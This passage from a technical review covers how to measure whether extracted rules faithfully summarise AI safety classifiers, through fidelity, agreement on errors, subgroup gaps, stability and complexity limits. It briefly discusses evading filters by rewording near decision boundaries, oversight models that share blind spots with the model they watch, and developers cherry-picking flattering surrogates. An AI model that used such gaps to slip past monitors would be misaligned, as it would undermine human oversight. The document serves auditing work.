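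All of these scores except recall depend on how common flags are in the test data. Suppose the researcher tests the same rules on 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged messages. The rules still catch 80% of the flagged messages and wrongly flag about 0.4% of the others, but fidelity falls from 99.4% to 89.8%, precision rises from 67% to 99.5%, and kappa rises from 0.72 to 0.80. Benchmarks are often balanced in this way, so precision on them is a poor guide to precision on live traffic. For example, *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested extracted rules on six two-class tasks where always guessing the more common verdict matched the classifier only 50% to 57% of the time.

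Agreement scores that correct for chance still depend on how common positive cases are. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compared four AI systems that looked for debt covenants in company filings. Changing the rule on document scope raised Cohen's kappa for all six pairs of systems but lowered an alternative measure, Gwet's AC1, for all six. The measures moved in opposite directions only because their chance corrections respond differently to the share of positive cases.

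Researchers can report fidelity separately for each verdict, a remedy that *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists for unbalanced data. In the example, fidelity is 80% on flagged messages and 99.6% on unflagged ones, and neither figure depends on the ratio of flagged to unflagged messages. Better still, researchers can publish the four counts in the table so that readers can calculate every measure above.

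### Agreement on the classifier's errors

Auditors often want a rule summary to help them find a classifier's mistakes, but fidelity gives those mistakes little weight. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of 10,000 messages correctly, and an auditor receives a summary that labels all of them correctly. The two agree on the 9,500 messages the classifier gets right and disagree on the other 500, so the summary's fidelity is 95%. The summary would in effect restate the policy, and the auditor would learn of none of the 500 mistakes from it.

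Agreement on errors measures what is missing here. It is the share of the classifier's wrong verdicts that the rules reproduce. If a is the classifier's accuracy, then

fidelity = a × (agreement where the classifier is right) + (1 − a) × (agreement on errors).

When the classifier's accuracy a is 0.95, a summary that reproduces all of its mistakes scores only five percentage points higher in fidelity than one that reproduces none. The table shows three summaries of the same classifier with identical fidelity.

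| Errors reproduced | Disagreements elsewhere | Fidelity | Agreement on errors | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 500 | 0 | 95% | 0% | 0 |
| 250 of 500 | 250 | 95% | 50% | 0.47 |
| 500 of 500 | 500 | 95% | 100% | 0.64 |

The last column shows error consistency, a related measure from *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared neural networks with people. It applies Cohen's kappa to whether each system is right or wrong on each input. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that it is always 0 when exactly one of the two systems is perfect, as in the first row. Its possible range also depends on how far apart the two accuracies are, so the third summary scores only 0.64 even though it reproduces every error. Agreement on errors suits an audit better because it directly gives the chance that a given mistake of the classifier also appears in the rules.

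*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends error consistency to take account of the models' probabilities. Its concern is that an AI overseer may make the same mistakes as the model it oversees and so fail to notice them. An auditor using a rule summary, by contrast, hopes the rules make the same mistakes as the classifier they summarize.

Fidelity needs separate figures for false alarms and missed harms. Suppose that 30 of the 100 flags in the earlier example are false alarms and that the classifier also misses 20 harmful messages. The rule "never flag" matches the classifier on all 20 misses, which are 40% of its errors, without describing how it decides. If the extracted rules reproduce 18 of the 20 misses but only 12 of the 30 false alarms, they match the classifier on 60% of its errors, but an auditor looking for users whom the filter wrongly blocks would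 find fewer than half of the cases.

The share of the classifier's mistakes that the extracted rules reproduce also needs a baseline. Rules fitted to the correct labels will make some of the same mistakes, because crude rules and classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. The extracted rules have captured something specific to the classifier only if they reproduce more of its mistakes than rules fitted to the labels do.

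Few researchers report agreement on errors, though Gao and colleagues do (66.2% of 281 errors). This is probably because the measure requires correct labels, which take a lot of work to produce. If a classifier is wrong 5% of the time, people must label 2,000 messages to find about 100 errors, and the resulting agreement rate still has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Using a language model to label the messages reduces this work but can hide errors. In the study of debt covenants, a statistical model that estimated the correct answers from the four systems' answers treated any error that all four shared as correct. Similarly, if the labelling model makes the same mistakes as the classifier, those errors won't be counted. Audits should still report agreement on errors, using labels from people, because a summary with 99% fidelity may reproduce none of the faults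 the auditor is looking for.

Rules with high fidelity can still be a poor replacement for the classifier. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates matched their networks closely but predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. These surrogates missed the small part of the networks' behaviour that made the networks worth using.

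### Groups of inputs

A fidelity score applies only to the kind of inputs used in the test. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes fidelity on a particular set of examples from probabilistic fidelity, which is the chance of agreement on a new input from a stated distribution. Fidelity on the examples is a fair estimate of probabilistic fidelity only if the examples come from that distribution.

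Even then, an average can hide a group of messages on which the rules match the classifier poorly. Suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 messages are in English and account for 38 of the 60 disagreements, while the other 500 are in Swahili and account for 22. Fidelity is 99.4% overall, but 99.6% for English and 95.6% for Swahili. The rules are eleven times as likely to disagree with the classifier on a Swahili message as on an English one.

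*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines two measures of such differences. The maximum fidelity gap from average is overall fidelity minus fidelity for the worst-described group, or 3.8 points in the example. The mean fidelity gap amongst subgroups is the average difference over all pairs of groups, or 4.0 points here. Balagopalan and colleagues tested both measures on four data sets about people. For small decision trees that imitated a neural network predicting which law students would pass the bar exam, fidelity for the worst-described racial group was 11.5 points below average. For surrogates that add up a separate curve for each feature, it was 13.5 points below. On the other three data sets, the corresponding gaps were at most 1.5 points.

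The group that the trees described least accurately was not always the smallest. Training the trees on equal numbers of examples from each group did not reliably close the gaps in fidelity, and using fewer features to get a shorter summary sometimes widened them.

Fidelity gaps also distort how biased a classifier appears. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the size of a surrogate's error in the difference between two groups' flag rates equals the difference between its average signed errors on the two groups. For instance, suppose a filter flags 6% of posts in one dialect and 2% in another, while its surrogate flags 3% and 2%. The surrogate is three percentage points too low for the first dialect and right on average for the second, so it shows a difference of one point when the real difference is four. Somebody could produce such a surrogate on purpose. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*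 (2021) warns against relying on fidelity alone to detect this, and suggests that low fidelity on particular subgroups might reveal it. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, add that every imperfect surrogate has some fidelity gaps, so a gap doesn't prove intent.

For a safety classifier, the groups worth checking include languages, dialects, categories of harm, known jailbreak techniques and borderline inputs. Burger trained a small neural network on an artificial problem with two features, picked 50 points where the network was almost undecided, and fitted a simple surrogate to the network's outputs in the area around each one. The average squared difference between the surrogate and the network was 0.109 close to the point and 0.054 over the whole area. Only 4.3% of the test inputs fell in the close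 region, so errors there barely affected the average. Attempts to get past a filter will often land near its boundary, where rules that look accurate on ordinary traffic may be least reliable.

### Artificial inputs, new traffic and new versions

Researchers who generate their own test inputs may measure fidelity on inputs that never occur. Burger added random noise to census records to create new ones, and about 73% of the new records were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. When a language model writes the test messages, the more likely problem is the difference in writing style mentioned earlier.

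Real traffic changes too. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) therefore treats a safety classifier's agreement with the written policy as varying over time, and a rule set's agreement with the classifier must also vary. A rule that was adequate in March may fail in June because users have found a new way to phrase requests.

Automatic detectors can give some warning when inputs change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested one detector on streams of inputs to four classifiers, including Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. The detector raised an alarm after the inputs changed in 91.5% of runs, and raised false alarms on 5.6% of comparison streams without a change. An alarm doesn't show whether the rules still match the classifier. Measuring fidelity requires no human labels, so the developer can check this by running the rules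 beside the classifier on live traffic and counting the disagreements every day, but an outside auditor who has only last year's test set can't.

The classifier also changes. The maintenance procedure in *Regime-Conditional Verification* first repairs a lightweight layer around the classifier, then retrains the classifier if that fails. Either step can change verdicts. If an update reverses the classifier's verdict on 0.5% of messages, the fidelity of the rules in the running example could fall from 99.4% to 98.9%, even though the rules had not changed. Gao and colleagues call their rules "checkpoint-specific, distribution-bounded approximations", meaning they apply to one saved version of a model and one kind of input. A fidelity score is therefore of little use without a version number and a date.

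### How many cases to test

Suppose an auditor tests the rules on a random sample of cases that the classifier flagged and finds no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of this result in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. With 3,000 cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below about 0.1%. A single disagreement raises the limit to about 0.16%.

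The limit applies only to cases drawn in the same way. It does not cover next year's messages or messages from an attacker who searches for an exception.

Collecting the cases can also take a lot of traffic. If the classifier flags 1% of messages, finding 3,000 flagged cases takes about 300,000 messages. If it flags 0.05%, finding them takes about six million, so this test suits the developer or an auditor with access to the developer's logs.

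A sample of cases the classifier flagged can also reveal only the cases the rules miss, so the rule "flag everything" would pass this test perfectly. To find harmful requests that the classifier lets through although the rules say it blocks them, the auditor must sample messages that match the rules and check whether the classifier flags them. If it flags all 3,000 messages in such a sample, then fewer than about 0.1% of messages that match the rules get through. That rate is excellent for spam, but it could still let through one in every thousand requests about nerve agents.

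Ozaki and colleagues use a stronger kind of guarantee, known as probably approximately correct (PAC). A held-out test checks one finished rule set, but their theorem covers every tree of a given size at once. It therefore applies to whichever tree the algorithm picks and needs no separate test data, though it requires a larger sample. They extracted trees that predict whether a language model will fill a gap in a sentence with "he" or "she", and set the guarantee at 80% fidelity with 90% confidence. A tree with three tests that made no training errors needed 124 examples, and one with 18 tests needed 321. For 99.9% fidelity, the same formula would require about 59,000 examples for the larger tree. The formula also assumes that some tree in the permitted class matches the model exactly, which is doubtful for a guard model and a handful of predicates. The case study had only 360 possible sentences,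 so the researchers could have queried the model on all of them and computed fidelity exactly.

### Stability

A rule summary is stable if a second extraction from the same model gives much the same rules. In the experiments by Bastani and colleagues described earlier, repeated extractions from one model shared only about two thirds of their tests, even with the larger sample.

Fidelity does not reveal this problem. Burger used local linear surrogates to explain 250 predictions of a model trained on census data, then repeated this with a fresh sample from the same records. The feature with the most weight changed in 8.0% of the explanations. When Burger shuffled the features of the sampled records so that they no longer varied together, the top feature changed in 20.4%. In both cases, the average disagreement with the model on separate test records hardly changed. Burger's surrogates were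 linear models, but rule sets can have the same problem, because when two features usually occur together, a surrogate can use either one and give nearly the same verdicts.

The older literature uses a related term, consistency, with a different meaning. In the survey by El Mekkaoui and colleagues, it refers to whether the extracted rules make the same predictions after the network is retrained. An auditor of a fixed classifier should instead repeat the extraction, perhaps ten times with different samples, and report how often the resulting rule sets give the same verdict and how many of their rules recur. If the verdicts match but the rules don't, the data are not enough to determine which rules describe the classifier, so nobody should read much into the wording of any one version.

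Instability may also let a developer choose the most flattering of several equally faithful rule sets to publish. Hinns and colleagues studied this kind of selection for explanations of single decisions and found it very hard to detect afterwards, even for an auditor with full access to the procedure. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures instead. For rule summaries, this would mean fixing the predicates, the size limit and the random seed before anyone sees the results.

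### Coverage and size

Coverage is the share of a classifier's decisions, or of its flags, that the rules account for. A rule set with a default such as "otherwise, acceptable" classifies every message, so it covers 100% of decisions even if it explains little. Coverage of flags is more informative. If every rule leads to "flag", this coverage equals recall, which is 80% in the running example.

Individual rules can differ widely. *Unifying VXAI* notes that the fidelity of a single rule may be expressed as its precision. Suppose the example contains three rules that never overlap:

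| Rule | Messages matched | Flagged by the classifier | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 50 | 96% |
| 2 | 22 | 20 | 91% |
| 3 | 46 | 10 | 22% |

None of the rules has a precision close to the overall 67%. Dropping rule 3 would reduce the disagreements from 60 to 34 and raise fidelity to 99.7%, but coverage of flags would fall from 80% to 70%. An overseer may well prefer to keep rule 3 and mark it as bad, as a sign that the classifier is doing something in that area that the predicates don't capture.

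El Mekkaoui and colleagues use a rule set's size, meaning the number of rules and the number of conditions in each, to measure how easily people can understand it. This measure is rough because it counts "the message contains the word *gun*" and "the message seeks to cause harm" as one condition each, even though two people would apply the first identically and could argue at length over the second. Larger rule sets can usually match a classifier better, so a fidelity score means little without the rule set's size. A developer who reports fidelity at several sizes shows readers how much fidelity each extra rule adds.

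### Matching verdicts and matching reasons

Rules can match a classifier's verdict on every test message even if they are based on different features. Suppose a classifier flags weapon messages that contain the phrase "how do I", and every test message that asks for instructions happens to use that phrase. The rule "names a weapon and asks for instructions" then has perfect fidelity. The rule sounds like a sensible policy, but the classifier depends on the exact phrase, so anyone can evade it by writing "tell me how to" instead.

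More test messages of the same kind would not expose the difference. The auditor has to separate the two explanations, for example by writing 50 requests for weapon instructions without the phrase and 50 harmless remarks about weapons with it. If the classifier allows the first group and flags the second, the rule is wrong about the reason. This test works only for explanations that somebody has thought of. Stability across repeated extractions is a partial check, because the extractions may switch between two predicates that give the same results on the test data. This check fails if the shortcut was never among the predicates.

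### What a usable report would state

The following table sets out the figures that an overseer needs, using the running example and invented values where the example has none.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier version and test inputs | Version 4.1; 10,000 random messages from March |
| Verdict counts | Both flag 80; classifier only 20; rules only 40; neither 9,860 |
| Fidelity, beside that of "never flag" | 99.4%, against 99.0% |
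| Share of flags missed, with 95% interval | 20% (13% to 29%) |
| Agreement on errors | 12 of 30 false alarms; 18 of 20 missed harms |
| Lowest fidelity in any group tested | 95.6% (Swahili) |
| Stability over ten extractions | Rules 1 and 2 recur in all ten, rule 3 in four |
| Size | Three rules, seven conditions |
| Precision of each rule | 96%, 91%, 22% |
| Tests that separate rival reasons | 100 messages written for the purpose, with results |

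The developer should also attach the 60 messages on which the rules and the classifier disagree, or a random sample if there are thousands, so that readers can look for a missing predicate.

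## Mathematical limits on small rule sets

A low fidelity score may mean that the researcher found a poor rule set, or that no short rule set matches the classifier. Theory covers both how much computation it takes to find a short description and how long an exact one has to be.

### Size depends on the rule language

Suppose a classifier checks each message for 11 cues, such as urgency, a request for secrecy or the name of a chemical, and flags the message if at least 6 are present. This threshold takes one sentence to state, but an equivalent list of rules of the form "if these cues are present, then flag" needs 462 rules with six conditions each.

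Some rule has to flag each message that contains exactly six cues, and that rule must require all six. If it left one out, it would also flag the same message with that cue removed, which the classifier allows because only five cues remain. Each set of six cues therefore needs its own rule, and there are 11!/(6! × 5!) = 462 such sets. Letting rules also require that certain cues be absent doesn't shorten the list, for the same reason. A decision tree needs 924 branches, 462 for each verdict.

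A single "at least 6 of these 11" rule, known as an M-of-N rule, can replace 462 rules that each list six cues. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, used M-of-N rules to summarise trained networks and found that they closely reproduced the networks' accuracy. A rule count therefore means little unless the rule language is also stated. The single rule is easy to apply, but it covers 1,024 combinations of cues, and a reader may not notice that some of them are innocent.

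*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) uses M-of-N rules to describe single units of an image network. Each rule's score is its error plus a penalty for complexity, as with optimised rule lists. An exhaustive search returns the most accurate rule of any length if there is no penalty, but a large enough penalty makes it return either a single condition or a rule that always gives the same answer.

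Other classifiers defeat short M-of-N rules too. The standard example is parity: flag a message if it contains an odd number of the 11 cues. Adding or removing any cue reverses the verdict, so every ordinary rule must mention all 11. An exact description takes 1,024 such rules, or a tree with 2,048 branches. Approximation doesn't help either. If all combinations of cues are equally common, a tree that tests at most ten cues on each branch has a fidelity of exactly 50%, because the untested cue still decides the verdict. A greedy tree learner can't even choose a first test, since none of them lowers the impurity. (An ordered list of M-of-N rules does manage it in 11 steps: "if at least 11 are present, flag; otherwise, if at least 10, allow", and so on.)

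A safety policy could plausibly depend on the parity of two cues, although nobody would write one about odd numbers of cues in general. For example, a monitor might flag an AI agent whenever a file is labeled private and its folder public, or the reverse. Gao and colleagues point out that a linear scorecard, which adds up a weight for each cue and compares the total with a threshold, can't express this pattern. If the four combinations of labels are equally common, the best scorecard classifies three of them correctly, while a decision tree with three tests classifies all four correctly.

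All these sizes also depend on the available predicates. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, prove that for any classifier and any sufficiently simple collection of predicates, exactly one of three things is true:

- For some inputs, no tree over the predicates comes arbitrarily close to the classifier.
- Trees can come as close as anyone likes, but no limit on their depth holds for every distribution of inputs.
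- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

Their example is a classifier that accepts the points inside a circle, with straight cuts as predicates. If all the cuts must run in the same direction, no tree can reproduce the circle. If the cuts can run in any direction, a polygon can approximate it, but the polygon probably needs more sides as the inputs get closer to the circle's edge. If no inputs fall in a thin ring just outside the circle, a single polygon whose edges lie within that ring classifies every input correctly. Attackers who probe a filter's boundary push inputs into that ring.

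When the predicates form a finite list, as in most rule summaries, the middle case cannot occur. A tree that tests every predicate is exact if the predicates determine the verdict. If a needed predicate is missing, like fiction in the weapon example, no tree is exact. The guarantee of a fixed depth also doesn't limit how large that depth is, so it could be 5 or 5,000. Bressan and colleagues leave open how much computation it takes to find the tree.

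### Exact rules from a small network

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracts rules that give the same output as a neural network on every possible input. The method relies on how the ReLU, the most common type of artificial neuron, works. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is a linear function within any group of inputs for which the sum keeps the same sign. The method writes rules that define these groups for the first layer of neurons, combines them to get the groups for the next layer, and then lists the groups for which the network outputs "yes".

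Their worked example is a network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe. The first of its two hidden neurons adds 4 for red or 1 for yellow, then 1 for small or 2 for medium or big, and subtracts 5. Negative totals become 0, so the neuron outputs 1 for red tomatoes that are medium or big and 0 for all others. The second neuron has different weights but gives the same outputs. The network adds the two outputs, subtracts 1, and classifies the tomato as ripe if the result is positive. The rules "red and medium" and "red and big" describe the network exactly.

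Lal and Mithal then trained networks with hidden layers of six and three neurons on four benchmark data sets with six to nine features. They compared the exact rule list with a pruned one that kept only rules matching at least one training example.

| Data set | Exact rules | Rules after pruning | Fidelity after pruning | Share of network's errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
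| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car ratings | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The exact lists have 100% fidelity, but nobody could understand nine hidden neurons by reading 12,802 rules. The lists are long partly because the method makes every rule use the features in a fixed order, which splits broad rules into many narrow ones, as Lal and Mithal acknowledge. A shorter exact list may therefore exist.

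Pruning worked well on the income data, where 4% of the rules kept almost all the fidelity. On the nursery data, removing 38 of 280 rules lowered fidelity by only 1.5 points, but the list stopped reproducing nearly half of the network's errors. Every rule in these lists outputs "yes", and the default is "no", so removing rules can only turn a "yes" into a "no". The lost errors must therefore all be cases where the network wrongly answered "yes". In a safety filter these would be the false alarms, so an auditor reading the pruned list would think the filter more lenient than it is.

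Lal and Mithal argue that rules from a network's internals explain its errors better than black-box rules do, because black-box rules depend on the training data. This is true of their exact lists, but their pruned lists depend on the training data too. On the nursery errors, a simplified version of TREPAN did better than the pruned lists, with 87.5% agreement against 53.1%.

### The cost of finding the shortest rules

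Finding a short rule set can take far too long, even if one exists. Gao and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find the fewest variables a linear scorecard needs to match a classifier on a given list of inputs. Nobody knows of a fast algorithm that solves every case of an NP-hard problem, and finding one would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems.

Their proof uses the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Each item becomes a message that the classifier flags, and each set becomes a cue that appears in the messages for its items. One more message contains no cues, and the classifier allows it. A scorecard can separate a flagged message from the allowed one only if the flagged message contains at least one of the cues it uses. The smallest group of cues that works for every flagged message therefore corresponds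 to the fewest sets that contain every item.

A greedy search can choose more cues than a rule needs. Suppose there are 14 flagged messages. Cue A appears in the first seven and cue B in the last seven, so "flag if A or B" is exact. Cue C appears in four messages from each half, cue D in two others from each half, and cue E in the remaining one from each half. A greedy search picks C first because it covers eight messages, while A and B cover seven each. It then picks D, which adds four messages where A or B would add three, and finally E, so it uses three cues instead of two. Pruning can't shorten this rule because removing any of the three cues would leave some messages unflagged.

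Exhaustive search avoids this problem, but it is practical only for very small rule sets. With 1,000 candidate cues, there are 499,500 pairs but about 4 × 10^34 sets of sixteen. Gao and colleagues searched all single variables and pairs to prove that 90% fidelity on the data used to fit the rules required exactly one variable for their spam classifier, two for toxicity and three for formality.

*Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about trees. The basic idea uses a classifier that flags a message if it contains exactly two cues and the two form a forbidden pair. A tree can first test a group of cues that includes at least one member of every forbidden pair, and allow any message that contains none of them. A smaller group gives a smaller tree, but finding the smallest such group is a well-known NP-hard problem.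 The final proof uses a more elaborate classifier of this kind and shows that the task stays hard even if the tree may disagree with the classifier on some small fixed share of inputs. According to *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), later work by Koch and colleagues extended the hardness result to trees larger than the smallest by any constant factor.

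The result of Koch and colleagues holds even when the searcher has a complete description of the classifier. Access to a guard model's weights therefore doesn't get around it in general, though particular classifiers may be much easier to distill.

### What queries make easier

An outside auditor may have only a log of messages and verdicts, without permission to send new messages. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) considers classifiers that a tree with no more branches than there are predicates can describe exactly. If a standard assumption in cryptography is correct, no algorithm can learn all of these classifiers from random examples alone in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). The assumption is that computers can't efficiently tell certain noisy linear equations from random numbers,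 and much of modern encryption relies on it. The result holds even for learners whose output isn't a readable tree.

Some classifiers are much easier to learn with queries than from random examples. Suppose the verdict depends on only 5 of 1,000 predicates. Given two inputs with different verdicts, an auditor can find one predicate that matters in about ten queries by changing half of the remaining differing predicates at a time. Finding all five and recording the verdict for each of their 32 combinations takes perhaps a few hundred queries. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) cites a conjecture under which learning the same classifier from noisy random examples may take on the order of 1,000^5, or 10^15, steps.

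Queries also work well if adding a cue can never turn a flag into an acceptance. The auditor takes a flagged message and removes cues one by one, restoring any cue whose removal makes the flag disappear. The cues that remain form one minimal rule. The auditor then looks for a flagged message that no rule covers yet and repeats the process. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) credits this kind of algorithm to Leslie Valiant and Dana Angluin in the 1980s. For the 6-of-11 classifier, each round takes at most 11 queries, but there are 462 rounds, one for each rule. To remove a cue from text, the auditor also has to rewrite the message without changing anything else the classifier might react to.

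For trees in general, the best results assume that all inputs are equally likely. In that setting, *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives a query algorithm that runs in n^O(log log n) time for n predicates, compared with the previous best of n^O(log n). For 1,000 predicates, ignoring the constants hidden by the notation, that is roughly 10^10 steps instead of 10^30. *Open Problem* (2022) asks for a truly polynomial-time algorithm.

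Real inputs are far from equally likely. If they were, a typical message would have about 500 of the 1,000 properties, and a quarter of messages would be both threatening and written in Swahili. An auditor would at least want the algorithm to refuse to answer when its assumption about the inputs is false. Lange and Qiao (2025) prove in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* that an algorithm that uses queries and has this safeguard can't be much faster than the best one that learns from random examples alone. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) builds on the algorithm of Blanc and colleagues to give a tree learner with such a check, but its running time again has the logarithm of the tree's size in the exponent.

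### When internals make distillation efficient

In Boix-Adserà's theory of distillation, the distiller has the whole model and a random sample of inputs, and must produce a simpler model that agrees with the original on nearly all new inputs. Distillation can't be harder than learning from examples, because the distiller can always use the model only to label the sample and then learn from those labeled examples.

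Boix-Adserà's main theorem gives an efficient method for distilling a network into a decision tree under two assumptions. The network must already compute a small tree exactly, however its weights encode it, and its activations must represent every step of that tree linearly. For a tree that tests "names a weapon" and then "asks for instructions", some weighted sum of the activations, without very large weights, must equal 1 when a message meets both conditions and 0 otherwise. The second assumption is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, for which he cites a good deal of evidence from trained networks.

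The algorithm fits a linear probe for each single condition and keeps the conditions that the activations represent well. It then extends each of these by one more condition, fits new probes, and repeats until the combinations are as long as the tree is deep. The list of kept combinations can't grow too long, because activations of limited size can represent only so many combinations with small weights. A second stage assembles the best tree from this list. If all inputs are equally likely, the running time is polynomial. For arbitrary inputs it grows exponentially with the tree's depth, so the method is efficient only for shallow trees.

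Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to imitate random trees over 100 yes-or-no features. For four of five trees of depth 5, the extracted tree was correct on essentially all inputs, and for the fifth it was correct on 97%. The algorithm tried only about 0.02% of the possible combinations. When it kept 10 combinations at each level instead of 1,000, the extracted trees were correct on only 69% to 81% of inputs.

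These networks met the first assumption because their training data came from small trees. A guard model learns from examples of harmful and harmless text, so there is no particular reason to expect a small tree inside it. If no tree matches the model exactly, the distiller has to look for the best imperfect one, and the theoretical guarantees are much weaker. Boix-Adserà shows that when an exact match is always possible, the number of samples needed doesn't depend on how complex the models are. But for some types of model that can only be matched imperfectly, no finite number of samples is enough.

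### Worst cases and real messages

Worst-case bounds can be far larger than the trees learned in ordinary cases. Moakhar and colleagues prove an upper bound on the size of the tree that the usual greedy method builds when the predicates are independent of one another. For a classifier that a balanced tree with eight branches describes exactly, and an allowed error of 10%, the bound is (e/0.1)^9, or about 8 trillion branches. Greedy learners generally build much smaller trees than this, and in the earlier weapon example one found the exact tree with three tests.

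The hardness results have the same limitation. They show only that some classifiers, on some inputs, have no short description, or none that anyone can find quickly. A guard model might be one of these classifiers, or it might be much simpler on the messages people actually send.

In practice, a few rules can be enough to reproduce the 6-of-11 classifier's decisions. Number the cues from 1 to 11, and suppose that every flagged message in real traffic contains at least ten of them. Three rules are then enough: flag a message if it contains cues 1 to 6, cues 6 to 11, or cues 1 to 5 and 11. A message that lacks only one cue always matches at least one of these rules, and a message with fewer than six cues matches none. The other 459 rules would never make a difference. But if users start sending messages with exactly six cues, the classifier will flag all 462 combinations, and the three rules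 will catch only three of them. Whether a short rule set is good enough therefore depends on the traffic as well as the classifier. Researchers can find out only by extracting rules from real classifiers and testing them on real messages.

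## Experiments with rules made of words and concepts

Few researchers have extracted rules from a guard model and measured how well the rules match its verdicts. In the main experiment, Gajcin and colleagues at IBM used the same two guard models to compare word predicates, such as "the message contains *kill*", with concept predicates, such as "the message describes violence". Word predicates are easier to check, but concept predicates are closer to the way people state a policy.

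### Rules made of words

Both methods begin by finding the words that influenced individual verdicts. A common tool for this is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, introduced in 2016). LIME makes many variants of one message by deleting or replacing words, has the classifier score each variant, and fits a simple model that predicts the score from the remaining words. Suppose a classifier gives the earlier question about cutting the heads off fish a harm score of 0.8. If the score averages 0.3 without "cut off" and 0.9 without "fish", LIME gives "cut off" a large weight towards "harmful" and "fish" a small weight towards "harmless". These weights apply only to that message, and LIME computes them partly from broken sentences that no user would send.

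Other tools often give different answers. *From large language models to small logic programs* (Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024) compared LIME with six alternatives on nine text datasets. Most pairs of tools gave word scores that hardly correlated, even though they were explaining the same model. The scores from LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known tools, showed no correlation.

Agiollo and colleagues also introduced GELPE, which turns the output of any one of these tools into rules for a whole classifier. GELPE averages each word's weight over many messages and keeps the highest-scoring words for each verdict (between 50 and 250 in the experiments). It adds pairs of these words that occur close together. Each message becomes a row of yes-or-no entries showing which of these words and pairs it contains. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to the classifier's verdicts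 on these rows, and GELPE converts the tree into an ordered list of rules.

The GELPE experiments used BERT, an older and much smaller language model than today's guard models, trained to sort texts into categories. For spam comments on YouTube, 32 rules with an average of 6.7 conditions had a fidelity of 88%, and 57 rules with an average of 9.4 conditions reached 94%. Some rules were informative, such as those that treated "subscribe" and the misspelling "suscribe" as signs of spam. But fidelity depended heavily on the tool that chose the words. With SHAP in place of LIME and the same limit of 50 words per verdict, it was 43%, lower than the 50% expected from random guessing.

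No version exceeded 63% on tweets about Hurricane Sandy, which BERT had to sort by moral value. The LIME version scored between 86.2% and 86.8% on a collection of spam and legitimate text messages, however many words it used. About 87% of those messages are legitimate, so a single rule that labels every message legitimate would do about as well.

### Rules made of concepts

Gajcin and colleagues build concept rules in two stages. The first, CLoVE, explains single verdicts in the form "harmful because of these concepts, despite those". For the fish question, it works as follows:

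1. A language model other than the guard writes an argument that the question is harmful and another that it is harmless, and condenses each into a few concepts.
2. LIME finds the words that pushed the guard towards each verdict: "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
3. Another model call, the verifier, discards any concept that these words do not support.

The model in step 1 is instructed to argue for both verdicts, so its concepts are weak evidence about the guard. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) point out in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* that language models tend to justify whatever a question presupposes. To get explanations from GPT-4o-mini, they asked it both why a prompt was safe and why it was unsafe, and used its answers only if it rejected the false premise. CLoVE keeps both arguments and relies on the verifier to filter them.

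The verifier checks only that a concept fits the influential words. The words "cut off" fit the concept "cutting off heads", but they fit "instructions for violence" just as well, and the two concepts would make very different rules. Gajcin and colleagues describe the verified concepts as sufficient to flip the verdict, but no step in CLoVE removes a concept from the message and queries the guard again.

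The second stage, GloVE, merges thousands of such explanations into one policy. It links each "because" concept to the "despite" concepts that occurred with it, then repeatedly groups similar concepts. For each group, a language model generates several labels, and a program called FactReasoner estimates how likely each concept is to imply each label. GloVE selects the label that the most concepts imply and replaces those concepts with it, keeping their links.

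Gajcin and colleagues prove that merging preserves every original link, but merging can also create combinations that no explanation contained. Suppose one explanation has "knife attack, despite fiction" and another has "poisoning, despite medical question". If GloVE merges the two harms into "violence", the rule also covers a knife attack in a medical question, which the guard may well allow. They also prove a lower bound on how strongly the original concepts support a merged one, but this bound shrinks with every round of merging. With a FactReasoner threshold of 0.9, ten rounds multiply it by 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

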